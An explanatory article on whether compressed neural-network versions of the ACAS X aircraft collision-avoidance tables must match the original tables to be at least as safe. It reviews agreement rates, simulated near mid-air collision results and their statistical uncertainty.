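# Must a neural network collision-avoidance system match the table it replaces to be at least as safe?

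## What is being replaced, and by what?

An airborne collision-avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision looks possible within about half a minute, issues an instruction for avoiding it. It is a last resort for when airspace design and air traffic controllers have failed to keep two aircraft apart. The newest family of these systems, ACAS X, takes its instructions from very large tables of numbers. The table for turning manoeuvres is too big for current aircraft computers, so researchers have trained small neural networks to replace it. The networks sometimes give a different instruction from the table. Whether that makes them less safe depends partly on what the table is and where its numbers come from.

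### From TCAS II to ACAS X

The established system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II. The US Congress ordered large airliners to carry such equipment after a mid-air collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986, and a worldwide mandate followed in 2003. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes how it works. Once a second, the unit sends a radio query to nearby aircraft and works out their distance, bearing and altitude from the replies. It then extends its own aircraft's path and theirs in straight lines. If another aircraft's path comes too close to its own, the pilot first hears "traffic, traffic" and then, 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision, an instruction such as "climb, climb". The software chooses between climbing and descending by modelling one standard manoeuvre of each kind and selecting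 the one that leaves more room between the aircraft. It never recommends a turn, because its bearing measurements are too imprecise to show whether left or right is better.

All of this consists of hand-written rules, which can fail when people behave in ways the rule-writers did not foresee. In 2002 two aircraft equipped with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany, and 71 people died. TCAS had instructed one crew to descend and the other to climb. The first crew obeyed, but the second descended because a controller had told it to. TCAS did not reverse its instructions, because its forecast assumed that the second aircraft was climbing.

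Engineers later wrote a fix for that situation. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, argued that the logic needed a more basic change, and described ACAS X, which their laboratory was developing for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). ACAS X replaces the rules with a table that a computer calculates from a statistical model of how aircraft and pilots behave. ACAS Xa is for large crewed aircraft and, like TCAS II, gives only vertical instructions. ACAS Xu is for uncrewed aircraft and can also order turns. *ACAS X*, an overview from the computing centre MGHPCC, also lists sXu for small drones and Xr for helicopters. Most of the work on neural networks concerns the turning logic of Xu.

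An advisory is the instruction the system gives. "Clear of conflict" (COC), which means no avoiding manoeuvre is needed, is also an advisory.

### Counting near collisions

Collisions between airliners are too rare (about one in 100 million flight hours, on Kuchar and Drumm's figures) to use for comparing two systems. Engineers instead count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come so close that whether they hit is largely a matter of chance. The usual definition is less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet horizontally. Studies of the turning logic simplify this to less than 500 feet apart horizontally while the aircraft have no vertical separation.

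Even NMACs are too rare to study from radar recordings alone, so engineers simulate them. They collect thousands of hours of radar data, pick out the occasions when aircraft came near each other, and use these to build an encounter model, which gives the likelihood of each geometry, speed and acceleration. Software draws random encounters from the model and runs each one twice from the same starting conditions, once with the collision-avoidance system and once without. The risk ratio is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. A risk ratio of 1 means that the system does not change the probability of an NMAC. Kuchar and Drumm report that in simulations of European airspace, TCAS had a risk ratio of about 0.02 when both aircraft carried it and both pilots complied, and 0.23 when one of the pilots did not respond.

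Because every encounter runs twice, engineers can also distinguish unresolved NMACs, which happen with or without the system, from induced NMACs, which happen only with it. Suppose 100 encounters in a large sample end in an NMAC when no aircraft has the system. With the system, 5 of those 100 still do, and so do 2 others that ended safely without it. The risk ratio is (5 + 2) / 100, or 0.07. Another system could have the same ratio with 7 unresolved NMACs and none induced.

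The same pairing can be used to compare an old and a new version of the logic. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested a European amendment to TCAS on encounters in which one crew ignores its advisory. In 22 per cent of the encounters where the amendment changed the vertical miss distance, the new logic avoided an NMAC that the old logic allowed, and in 2 per cent it allowed an NMAC that the old logic avoided. So a replacement can be much better overall and still make some safe encounters dangerous.

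### How the table is made

The designers of ACAS X treat an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which a situation, called a state, changes step by step, partly by chance and partly through the action someone takes. Each step may bring a reward or a penalty, and the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state and the action. Here the state describes where the two aircraft are and how they are moving, and the actions are the advisories. An NMAC carries a large penalty. Issuing or reversing an advisory carries a small one, because otherwise the best policy would be to alert all the time.

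A method called dynamic programming then finds the best advisory for every state by working backwards from the moment of possible collision. Kochenderfer and colleagues illustrate it with a grid whose columns are time steps and whose rows are heights relative to the other aircraft. In the last column, one cell is a collision and has a very high cost. For a cell one step earlier, the computer tries each advisory in turn. If the advisory is "climb", the aircraft will probably be one cell higher at the next step, but it may be two cells higher or still level. The computer averages the costs of those cells, weighted by probability, and adds the cost of issuing the advisory. The advisory with the lowest total is the best one for that cell, and that total becomes the cell's cost. The computer then moves back another column, until it has filled the grid.

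Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, write the same step as an equation, with rewards in place of costs:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Q(s, a) is the score of advisory a in state s. R is the immediate reward, which is negative for anything undesirable. T is the probability that state s′ comes next, and the last term is the score of the best advisory in s′. The discount factor γ makes the calculation converge. The finished table lists all the Q values.

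A score is therefore a forecast that depends on the designers' choice of T and R, and "the best advisory" means the best under those choices. They can be crude. In the open-source horizontal system that Julian and Kochenderfer built for research, each aircraft has three possible turn rates per step: a middle one with probability one half and two extremes with probability one quarter each.

### One lookup in the horizontal logic

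The early ACAS Xu table that Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, worked with describes an encounter by seven variables:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction in which the intruder lies, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own
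- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The table scores five advisories at each point of a grid: clear of conflict, weak left and weak right (turns of 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The grid has 120 million points, so the table contains 600 million scores.

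Suppose the intruder is 12,000 feet away, slightly to the left, crossing from left to right at the same altitude, and the previous advisory was clear of conflict. The measured values will rarely fall exactly on a grid point, so the software finds the nearest one and reads its five scores. Say these invented scores are −14 for clear of conflict, −6 for weak left, −7 for strong left, −9 for weak right and −10 for strong right. Weak left has the highest score, so the aircraft begins a gentle left turn. A second later the software repeats the process with new measurements. Because the previous advisory is now weak left, it reads a different part of the table, where the scores penalize a sudden switch to the right.

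The real system has imperfect sensors, so it looks up several possible states, weights their scores by how likely each state is, and adds them up before choosing an advisory. With several intruders, it combines the scores for each of them. It also applies "online costs", fixed adjustments that let designers tune its behaviour without computing a new table, for instance to keep a strong turn from ending too early. All of these steps require the scores themselves, not just which advisory scored best, so Julian and colleagues trained their networks to reproduce all five scores.

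### Why a network, and which one

The case for a network is that it needs less storage. Dynamic programming produces a horizontal table of hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers made it 180 times smaller by thinning it out where the scores change smoothly, but it still took up more than 2 GB. Julian and colleagues put the practical limit for older aircraft computers at around 120 MB. A modern computer could hold the table easily, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. The problem persists. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives 512 MB as the memory of the latest version of one widely known flight management computer.

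Julian, Lopez and colleagues, who proposed the network in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), also tried more conventional ways to compress the table, but these fell short. When they folded the table along its symmetries, the most faithful version needed 813 MB and even the roughest needed 173 MB. Decision trees, which sort states through a series of yes-or-no questions, could fit under 100 MB, but then chose a different advisory from the table in more than 6 per cent of states. The network needed about 600,000 numbers, or 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table's size, and chose a different advisory from the table in about 2 per cent of states.

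A network of this kind uses simple arithmetic to compute five scores from the state variables. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds the products, and replaces any negative result with zero before passing it on. Training adjusts the weights until the scores are close to the table's.

Even if the network's scores are close to the table's, it can give a different advisory, because a small error can change which advisory scores best when the top two are nearly tied. In the example above, weak left beat strong left by a single point, and the top two scores are similarly close in many states of the real table. The researchers therefore trained the network with a larger penalty for scoring the table's best advisory too low, or any other advisory too high, than for the opposite errors, which don't change which advisory scores best.

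The first network took 50 times as long as a table lookup, a drawback because the system may have to deal with up to 30 intruders within one second. Julian and colleagues solved this by splitting the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Those two variables determine which network to use, and the other five are its inputs. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 units and about 11,000 weights. Together they take up about as much space as the single large network, but only one has to run for any given state, which is slightly faster than a table lookup.

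Part of the logic is kept outside the networks. One rule in the table penalises "clear of conflict" when an alert is already under way and the aircraft are still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. This penalty creates a sharp jump in the scores, which networks reproduce badly, so the researchers took it out of the training data and had ordinary code add it back afterwards.

### What the studies examine, and what flies

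Nearly everything known about these networks comes from prototypes. Researchers outside the ACAS X programme could not get all of its tables, so Julian and Kochenderfer released two simplified systems, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, which they call "notional examples".

| System | States in the table | Advisories | Networks | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early ACAS Xu horizontal table | 120 million | 5 | one large, later 45 small | prototype, already reduced 180-fold |
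| HorizontalCAS | 21.8 million | 5 | 40 | both aircraft fly at fixed speeds |
| VerticalCAS | 36.4 million | 9 | 9 | original networks cover only intruders in level flight |

The best-known proofs about collision-avoidance networks also concern prototypes trained on an early ACAS Xu table. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full specifications of the real systems, ACAS Xa and Xu, have up to 10,000 times as many states as the two open-source tables. A result about HorizontalCAS is evidence about a method, and applies to a product only if someone repeats the work on that product.

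By late 2026, apparently no authority had certified a neural network version of ACAS X and no aircraft carried one in regular service, judging by the absence of public reports rather than an official statement. In 2018 Julian and colleagues called neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics "unprecedented", and in 2026 Christensen and colleagues still described their own design as a step towards certification.

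It is unclear whether the table-based ACAS Xa is already in use. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes it as already in the field. But an undated FAA briefing, written after March 2022, lists a standard for it with "No certifications granted". The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section by Section*, which summarises a 2026 bill, also treats its certification as still to come.

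The claim that a network gives the same advisories as the table is different from the claim that it is at least as safe. Researchers can check the first by comparing advisories state by state, without simulating any flight. To test the second, they have to follow encounters through to the end and count near mid-air collisions (NMACs). If the network gave the table's advisory in every situation an aircraft could meet, it would be exactly as safe as the table and would share all of its faults. If their advisories differ anywhere, the network does not match the table, but it could still be at least as safe.

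## What does it mean to match the table, and how closely do networks match it?

A network can match the table in at least four ways:

- On average, its scores are close to the table's.
- At every grid point, it gives the same advisory as the table.
- Between grid points, it gives only advisories that the table gives at one of the surrounding grid points.
- An aircraft that follows it flies the same path as an aircraft that follows the table.

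The list runs roughly from the weakest requirement to the strongest, but a network can meet a later one without meeting an earlier one. For instance, Christensen and colleagues trained their best networks to output only the best advisory. Those networks match the table's advisory at nearly every grid point but do not reproduce its scores.

### From score errors to changed advisories

The usual measure of score error is the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. The single large network that Julian and colleagues trained on the early ACAS Xu table had an error of 0.923. Linear regression, which estimates each score as a weighted sum of the seven variables, had an error of 17.9. That is about the standard deviation of the scores, so the regression did little better than guessing the average score every time.

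Whether an error changes the advisory depends on the gap between the top two scores. Suppose that no score is wrong by more than ε. In the worst case the best advisory's score is too low by ε and the runner-up's is too high by ε, so the advisory is certain to stay the same only if

$$Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a_2) > 2\varepsilon$$

where a₁ is the best advisory in state s and a₂ is the second best. A root mean squared error of 0.923 gives no such guarantee, because it is an average and some individual errors are larger. Even errors below the average can be enough. In the earlier example, weak left had a score of −6 and strong left −7. If a network estimates them at −6.8 and −6.5, its errors are only 0.8 and 0.5, but strong left now has the higher score. If it makes errors of the same size in the opposite directions, the estimates are −5.2 and −7.5, and weak left still wins.

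Training on ordinary squared error penalises those two outcomes equally. Julian and colleagues used an asymmetric loss, which multiplies the squared error when the error can change the advisory. The multiplier is four times as large for the best advisory as for the others, because every state has one best advisory and four others. The network kept only 72–74 per cent of the table's turn advisories with ordinary squared error, but 90–94 per cent with the asymmetric loss. The finished network disagreed with the table at 2.02 per cent of all 120 million grid points, including those where the table gives "clear of conflict".

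### Between the grid points

Because an aircraft is almost never exactly at a grid point, some rule has to fill the space in between. The earlier example used the nearest grid point. The software could also interpolate, which means averaging the scores of the surrounding points and giving more weight to the closer ones. The two rules can produce different advisories from the same table. Take two neighbouring grid points that differ only in the distance to the intruder, with these invented scores:

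| Distance | Strong left | Weak left | Clear of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 feet | −2 | −4 | −12 |
| 12,000 feet | −12 | −4 | −2 |

The nearest-point rule gives a strong left turn up to 11,000 feet and clear of conflict beyond that. Interpolation gives weak left from 10,400 to 11,600 feet, even though weak left is not the best advisory at either grid point. At 11,000 feet, weak left scores −4, while strong left and clear of conflict each score −7. The table has no entry for 11,000 feet, so neither answer is more faithful to it. If a network's advisory differs from "the table" at that distance, it differs from the table combined with a rule that someone chose.

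Papers disagree about which rule the original system used. Julian and colleagues state that it takes the nearest grid point, while Christensen and colleagues, citing the same work, write that the original implementations interpolate the scores. Julian and colleagues' account is better evidence for the early ACAS Xu table because they worked with that table.

Networks also differ in how they handle values between grid points. The networks of Julian and colleagues take the measured values directly, so their scores change smoothly as the aircraft moves. Christensen and colleagues round the measured values to the nearest grid point before running the network. Their network therefore runs only at grid points, and if it gives the table's advisory at every one, it behaves exactly like a table with the nearest-point rule.

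Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, set a requirement for the whole space that avoids choosing a single interpolation rule. They divided the space into boxes with a grid point at each corner. A network passes in a box if every advisory it gives anywhere inside is one that the table gives at some corner:

$$\text{advisories}_{\text{network}}(\text{box}) \subseteq \text{advisories}_{\text{table}}(\text{corners})$$

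In the example above, a network could give strong left or clear of conflict anywhere between 10,000 and 12,000 feet, but never weak left. The table would fail this test if the software interpolated its scores. Damour and colleagues applied the test to aircraft at the same altitude flying at one fixed pair of speeds, which gave 304,000 boxes. In 87 per cent of them the table allows a single advisory, so the network must give that advisory throughout the box. In the remaining 13 per cent the advisory changes somewhere in the box, and the test does not fix the exact point.

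Irfan, Julian and colleagues, in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, measured agreement between grid points for an early prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. They grouped neighbouring grid points with the same advisory into boxes. For a random sample of 36,375 boxes from 45 networks, about 1 per cent of the total, they used a verification program to calculate how much of each box's volume was free of any other advisory. The average network matched the table in 97.68 per cent of the volume, and the worst in 67.03 per cent. The method can understate agreement, because it fails a whole small cell if the network gives a different advisory anywhere inside. But the boxes leave out the zones between grid points with different advisories, where a network is most likely to go wrong.

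### Along a flight path

A collision-avoidance system makes a new decision every second, and each decision changes the situation in which it makes the next. Engineers call the controller and the moving aircraft together a closed loop. Bak and Tran (2022) point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that most formal analysis of these networks concerns single decisions. A typical property is that the network orders a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A network can satisfy that property and still fly into the intruder, because the property doesn't cover how far the aircraft turns or what the network orders a second later.

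A single disagreement can send two otherwise identical flights along different paths. Suppose that in one state the table gives weak left and the network gives clear of conflict. After one second, the aircraft following the table has turned by 1.5 degrees and the other has not. If both then fly straight at 700 feet per second, they are about 550 feet apart after 30 seconds, which is more than the 500 feet that defines an NMAC. In practice, the system would decide again after a second. But the previous advisory is one of the seven variables, so the two aircraft would be using different parts of the logic, and later decisions could shrink or increase the difference.

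Conversely, if the network and the table disagree only in states that an aircraft never reaches, every flight is the same with either one. Some flights could therefore end differently even if the two agree at 99.9 per cent of grid points, and all flights could end the same way even if the agreement rate is much lower.

### How often network and table agree

Most published figures concern grid points:

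| Source | Table | Networks | Grid points with the same advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and colleagues | early ACAS Xu, horizontal | one large | 97.98% |
| Irfan and colleagues | early ACAS sXu, horizontal | 50 small | 94.4% |
| Christensen and colleagues | HorizontalCAS | 40 small | 99.65% |
| Christensen and colleagues | VerticalCAS | 9 small | 97.77% |

The figures can't be used to rank the training methods, because some tables are harder to reproduce than others. HorizontalCAS fixes the aircraft's speeds, so each of its networks has three inputs instead of five and only 53,792 grid points to reproduce. Christensen and colleagues also trained every network five times and kept the best. The 97.98 per cent figure is for the single large network, not the 45 small ones that replaced it.

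All four figures count every grid point once, and at most points in tables of this kind the best advisory is clear of conflict. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, counted the clear-of-conflict states separately from the states in which the table orders a turn. They took five of the 45 publicly available ACAS Xu networks, one for each previous advisory, and compared their output with a set of ACAS Xu tables:

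| Network | Agreement where the table gives clear of conflict | Agreement where the table orders a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

An overall agreement rate would hide this difference almost completely. Suppose a table has 1,000 grid points, with clear of conflict at 900 of them and a turn at the other 100. A network with network 1's rates would agree with the table at 880 of the 900 points and 57 of the 100, for an overall rate of 93.7 per cent. That is close to what Irfan and colleagues report for their networks, yet the network would give the wrong advisory at 43 per cent of the points that need a turn. A device that always gave clear of conflict would score 90 per cent.

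Boniol and colleagues attribute the gap to the shape of the table. Clear-of-conflict states form large uniform regions, which are easy to approximate, while turn advisories occupy narrow regions with complicated borders. This explanation is plausible, and the figures from Julian and colleagues are consistent with it. With the asymmetric loss function, 6–10 per cent of turn advisories changed, compared with about 2 per cent of all advisories. But the 30–43 per cent loss is much larger, so the shape of the table may not be the only cause.

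### Were the networks compared with the right table?

Boniol and colleagues probably tested the networks against a table that they were not trained on. Their tables have 10 values for the time to loss of vertical separation, 41 for distance, 39 for each of the two angles and 12 for each of the two speeds, which gives 89.8 million states for each previous advisory, or about 449 million in all. The table that Julian and colleagues used for training had 24 million states for each previous advisory, or 120 million in all.

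The tables also have ten time values, while the public set has nine networks for each previous advisory, one per time value. The tables are probably newer than the networks, too, if they come from the European standard for ACAS Xu, which dates from December 2020. Boniol and colleagues cite that standard for the way the system looks up a state, and they call their tables certified, although a table in a published standard is not a certified product in service. Bak and Tran describe the networks as a compression of an early prototype, and Julian and colleagues published their method in 2018.

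Boniol and colleagues do not discuss this possibility and attribute all the disagreement to the networks' approximation of their tables. They also found that several properties other researchers had proved for some of the networks do not hold for the tables, and took this as a discrepancy between the networks and the reference logic. The same discrepancy would arise if the networks were based on different tables from those in the reference logic.

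How much a mismatch matters depends on what changed. If the newer table has a finer grid but the same underlying model and penalties, the networks should match it almost as well, since they can compute scores at any point. If the designers also changed the penalties, the borders between advisories will have moved. Such changes happen. Julian and colleagues switched to an updated table partway through their work because the first one too often interrupted an alert with "clear of conflict" and then resumed it.

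The comparison is also inexact because the public networks are not quite the ones whose training the 2018 paper describes. They have 50 units in each hidden layer, whereas the paper's small networks have 45. Boniol and colleagues picked the first network for each previous advisory, but they do not say whether they tested it only on states with the time value it was made for. A network applied to other time values would match the table less often.

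Another possible cause is the penalty on clear of conflict, which Julian and colleagues removed from the training data and added back with ordinary code. If the public networks were trained without this penalty and Boniol and colleagues didn't add it back, the networks would end alerts too early and so miss some of the table's turns. But this can't explain the lowest figure, which is for network 1. By Bak and Tran's numbering, that network is used when the previous advisory was clear of conflict, and the penalty applies only when an alert is already under way.

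The 57–70 per cent figure therefore measures how five public networks compare with a particular set of tables, and it is weak evidence of how closely a network can reproduce the table it was trained on. The 90–94 per cent figure from Julian and colleagues is better evidence of that, although it probably describes a much larger network. Someone could settle the question by training networks the same size as the public ones on the tables Boniol and colleagues used and counting the turn states again.

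### Grid points and situations in flight

Even a correct agreement rate over grid points does not measure how often an aircraft would meet disagreements in flight, because the grid was chosen for storage and calculation. In the thinned-out early ACAS Xu table, the points are densest where the scores change quickly. The rate also counts a combination of speeds and angles that occurs once in a million encounters as much as one that occurs every day.

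The distance to the intruder makes a particularly large difference. In the ACAS Xu table that Damour and colleagues used, 95 per cent of the advisories beyond 10,000 feet are clear of conflict. Below 5,000 feet, only 15 per cent are, and 74 per cent are strong turns. If the two rates for network 1 held at every distance, its overall agreement would be about 96 per cent beyond 10,000 feet and 63 per cent below 5,000 feet. Damour and colleagues found that agreement fell at shorter distances for the networks they trained. They add that the scores of the different advisories are very close together at very short range, which makes the best one hard to reproduce. Christensen and colleagues quote agreement rates of 95.4 and 95.8 per cent for two of those networks, but don't give the range of distances.

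An encounter also involves many decisions. If an aircraft passes through 40 states in 40 seconds, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of a disagreement, more than half of all encounters will contain at least one. Real disagreements cluster along the borders between advisories instead of occurring independently, so some encounters will contain several in a row and others none. But every encounter with an alert has to cross the border between clear of conflict and a turn at least once. To find the true share of encounters with a disagreement, researchers would have to run encounters from an encounter model and compare the network's advisory with the table's at each step. The agreement figures above do not come from such a test.

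### Why the other scores matter

So far, agreement has meant giving the same best advisory in a known state. Because the full system also uses the other advisories' scores, a network that reproduces only the best advisory can behave differently from the table.

To allow for imperfect sensors, the system takes several possible states s⁽ⁱ⁾, each with a weight b that reflects its probability, and chooses

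$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i b(s^{(i)})\,Q(s^{(i)},a)$$

which is the advisory with the highest weighted sum of scores. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of a harmless state, in which clear of conflict scores −2 and weak left −3, and a 40 per cent chance of a dangerous one, in which they score −20 and −5. The weighted sums are −9.2 for clear of conflict and −3.8 for weak left, so the system turns, although clear of conflict is the best advisory in the more probable state. A copy that stored only the best advisory for each state would contain no information about how bad clear of conflict is in the dangerous one. Its majority vote would be to fly on.

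When there are several intruders, the system either adds the scores for all of them or uses only the scores for the most threatening one. If the best advisory is a left turn for one intruder and a right turn for another, those two advisories alone do not determine what to do.

The online costs also act on the scores. One keeps a strong turn from ending too early by lowering the scores of clear of conflict and of weak turns. When Julian and colleagues applied these costs to their networks, the advisories changed less than the table's did. The asymmetric loss had helped the networks keep the table's advisories by pushing the best advisory's score up and the others down, but this widened the gap between them, and the adjustments were often too small to close it. Julian and colleagues corrected this by applying the online costs first and using the resulting best advisory in the loss, which brought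 the adjusted advisories closer to the table's.

Boniol and colleagues' alternative to the networks, a compressed copy of the tables, has the opposite limitation. It gives the correct advisory at every grid point but contains no scores, so it can handle only one intruder at a time. They estimate that storing the lowest cost would take about 15 more bits and make the copy substantially larger.

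## Do networks that depart from the table have more near collisions in simulation?

Some networks that depart from the table have more near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in simulation, but others don't. Julian and colleagues ran two studies in which an aircraft followed either the table or a network through simulated encounters. In the smaller study, a single large network had 18 per cent fewer NMACs than the table. In the larger one, an array of 45 small networks at first had 25 per cent more NMACs than the table, then about the same number after two changes to the training. The studies date from 2016 to 2018 and concern an early ACAS Xu prototype, but apparently nobody has published a larger comparison since.

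### One large network and four folded tables

Julian and colleagues first reported the smaller study in 2016. They drew 1.5 million encounters from an encounter model, with varied geometries and sensor noise. The intruder kept to its own flight path and did not coordinate with the other aircraft. Besides NMACs, the researchers counted encounters with an alert (any advisory other than clear of conflict) and encounters with a reversal (a switch between a left turn and a right turn).

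They also flew four of the folded tables, the copies they had compressed by exploiting the table's symmetries. This makes the study a useful test of whether closer agreement means fewer NMACs:

| Version | Grid points with a different best advisory | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | – | 1.546 | 55.5% | 0.74% |
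| Folded table, 813 MB | 0.34% | 1.545 | 55.5% | 0.74% |
| Folded table, 493 MB | 0.36% | 1.545 | 55.6% | 0.77% |
| Folded table, 447 MB | 5.98% | 1.296 | 65.3% | 0.68% |
| Folded table, 173 MB | 11.61% | 1.554 | 62.6% | 1.18% |
| Large network | about 2% | 1.272 | 53.1% | 0.69% |

The two most faithful copies had almost the same NMAC rate as the table. Among the less faithful copies, the amount of disagreement with the table does not predict the NMAC rate. The 447 MB copy changed the best advisory at 6 per cent of grid points and had 16 per cent fewer NMACs than the table. The 173 MB copy changed twice as many advisories and had about as many NMACs as the table, though it reversed advisories far more often.

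The 447 MB copy alerted in ten more encounters per hundred than the original table, and alerting more often is an easy way to prevent some NMACs. The network had fewer NMACs while alerting less. That would be an improvement, but Julian and colleagues warned in 2016 that it might not hold more widely. The encounter set concentrated on near misses, and a system that alerts earlier often adds alerts in encounters that would have ended safely without them.

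Neither study reports how many NMACs would occur without a collision-avoidance system. The published figures therefore give the ratio of the network's NMACs to the table's, but not the risk ratio of either, and they don't separate induced NMACs from unresolved ones.

### The 45 small networks

Julian and colleagues used 10 million encounters and the updated table in the larger study, so its results can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. They also counted split advisories, the interrupted alerts that had led them to update the table.

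| Version | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal | Encounters with a split advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.472 | 67.05% | 2.70% | 9.69% |
| First array of networks | 1.846 | 56.68% | 4.75% | 7.01% |
| After removing the penalty from training | 1.564 | 60.98% | 4.35% | 7.54% |
| After also training with online costs | 1.451 | 65.13% | 3.14% | 8.01% |

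The first array alerted in ten fewer encounters per hundred than the table did, and it reversed its advisories nearly twice as often. Julian and colleagues traced part of the problem to the 4,000-foot rule, which penalizes a clear-of-conflict advisory during an alert.

Most penalties spread through the table during dynamic programming. A state that leads to a penalized state gets a slightly worse score, and the effect shrinks with each earlier state, so scores change gradually. This penalty doesn't spread, because once the system gives clear of conflict, that becomes the previous advisory in the next second and the rule no longer applies. Scores therefore change abruptly at the boundary where the penalty starts. In one part of the table, far from the intruder, clear of conflict scores about zero on one side of this boundary and −15 or lower on the other.

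A network computes a continuous function, so it can only approximate an abrupt change in the scores with a very steep slope, which uses many of its weights. Each weight also affects scores elsewhere, so errors also appeared away from that change. When the researchers trained the networks on scores without the penalty, the fit improved even at close range, where the original scores had no abrupt change.

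Ordinary code can put the penalty back because the rule depends only on straight-line geometry. If **p** is the intruder's position relative to the aircraft and **v** is its relative velocity, the time and distance of closest approach are

$$t^* = -\frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{v}}, \qquad d^* = \lVert \mathbf{p} + t^*\mathbf{v} \rVert$$

Suppose the intruder is 10,000 feet ahead of the aircraft and 7,000 feet to its left, flying to the right, perpendicular to the aircraft's path, and both fly at 500 feet per second. Relative to the aircraft, the intruder moves 500 feet backwards and 500 feet to the right every second. They are closest after 17 seconds, when they are about 2,100 feet apart. Because that is less than 4,000 feet, the code lowers the score of "clear of conflict" if an alert is under way.

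This change cut NMACs by 15 per cent, but the networks still reversed much more often than the table. The online costs changed the networks' advisories too little, so strong turns could end too early. The system might then have to alert again, possibly in the other direction. When the networks were retrained with the online costs included, NMACs fell by another 7 per cent and reversals by more than a quarter.

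The final array had slightly fewer near mid-air collisions than the table, and fewer alerts and split advisories. It still reversed its advisories more often, in 3.14 per cent of encounters compared with 2.70 per cent for the table.

Among encounters with an alert, 14.5 per cent had a split advisory with the table and between 12.3 and 12.4 per cent did with each of the three arrays. Neither training change, then, made the networks more or less likely to interrupt an alert, and split advisories rose from 7.01 to 8.01 per cent of all encounters because more encounters had an alert. The training did change how often the networks reversed an advisory, since reversals occurred in 8.4, 7.1 and 4.8 per cent of encounters with an alert for the three arrays, compared with 4.0 per cent for the table.

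### How firm are the differences?

Julian and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but the published probabilities are enough for approximate ones. In 10 million encounters, a probability of 1.472 in 10,000 corresponds to 1,472 NMACs for the table, and the final array had 1,451. If every encounter counts equally and each version flew its own random sample, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of two counts n₁ and n₂ is roughly

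$$\frac{n_1}{n_2}\,\exp\!\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}\right)$$

| Network compared with its table | Ratio of NMACs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Large network, 1.5 million encounters | 0.82 | 0.68 to 1.00 |
| First array, 10 million encounters | 1.25 | 1.17 to 1.34 |
| Array trained without the penalty | 1.06 | 0.99 to 1.14 |
| Final array | 0.99 | 0.92 to 1.06 |

The first array had more near mid-air collisions (NMACs) than the table, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The final array could have anywhere from 8 per cent fewer NMACs than the table to 6 per cent more. Whether that is acceptable depends on how large an increase one would tolerate. The large network's advantage is borderline, since it rests on about 191 NMACs against the table's 232.

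Both assumptions behind these intervals are doubtful. The different versions probably flew the same encounters, at least in the smaller study. The 813 MB folded table and the original had NMAC rates of 1.545 and 1.546 per 10,000. Rates from two separate samples of that size would typically differ by several per cent, even if the systems were identical.

Simulating both systems on the same encounters makes the comparison more precise, because an encounter that ends in an NMAC with both doesn't show which is better. Suppose that 1,000 of the NMACs in the larger study happened with both the table and the final array. Then 472 happened only with the table and 451 only with the array, and the interval for the ratio narrows to between 0.95 and 1.03. The actual interval can't be calculated because Julian and colleagues do not report how many encounters ended differently with the two systems.

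Weighting can make the result less precise. Julian and colleagues weighted each of the 1.5 million encounters by how likely it is to occur, so that the set could include many dangerous encounters without exaggerating how common they are. The difference between 1.545 and 1.546 reflects these weights, because if all the encounters were weighted equally, it would amount to less than one encounter.

The true interval is narrower than the one above if a deliberately dangerous set produced thousands of NMACs with small, similar weights, and wider if a few NMACs had very large weights. For instance, if 10 of 200 NMACs carried half the total weight, the estimate would be only as precise as one from 38 equally weighted NMACs.

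The large network's advantage could easily disappear under weights like these. The first array's disadvantage is harder to explain this way because, even with separate samples, its interval would have to be more than three times as wide to include a ratio of 1. The weights would have to be so uneven that its 1,846 NMACs carried only as much statistical information as about 170 equally weighted ones.

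The researchers also reached the final array's result by repeatedly checking the simulation results, changing the training, and simulating again. If they used the same encounters each time, the last figure may make the array look slightly safer than it is. The risk seems small, because both changes corrected identifiable faults and neither was aimed at particular encounters. Testing the final array on new encounters would have removed the doubt.

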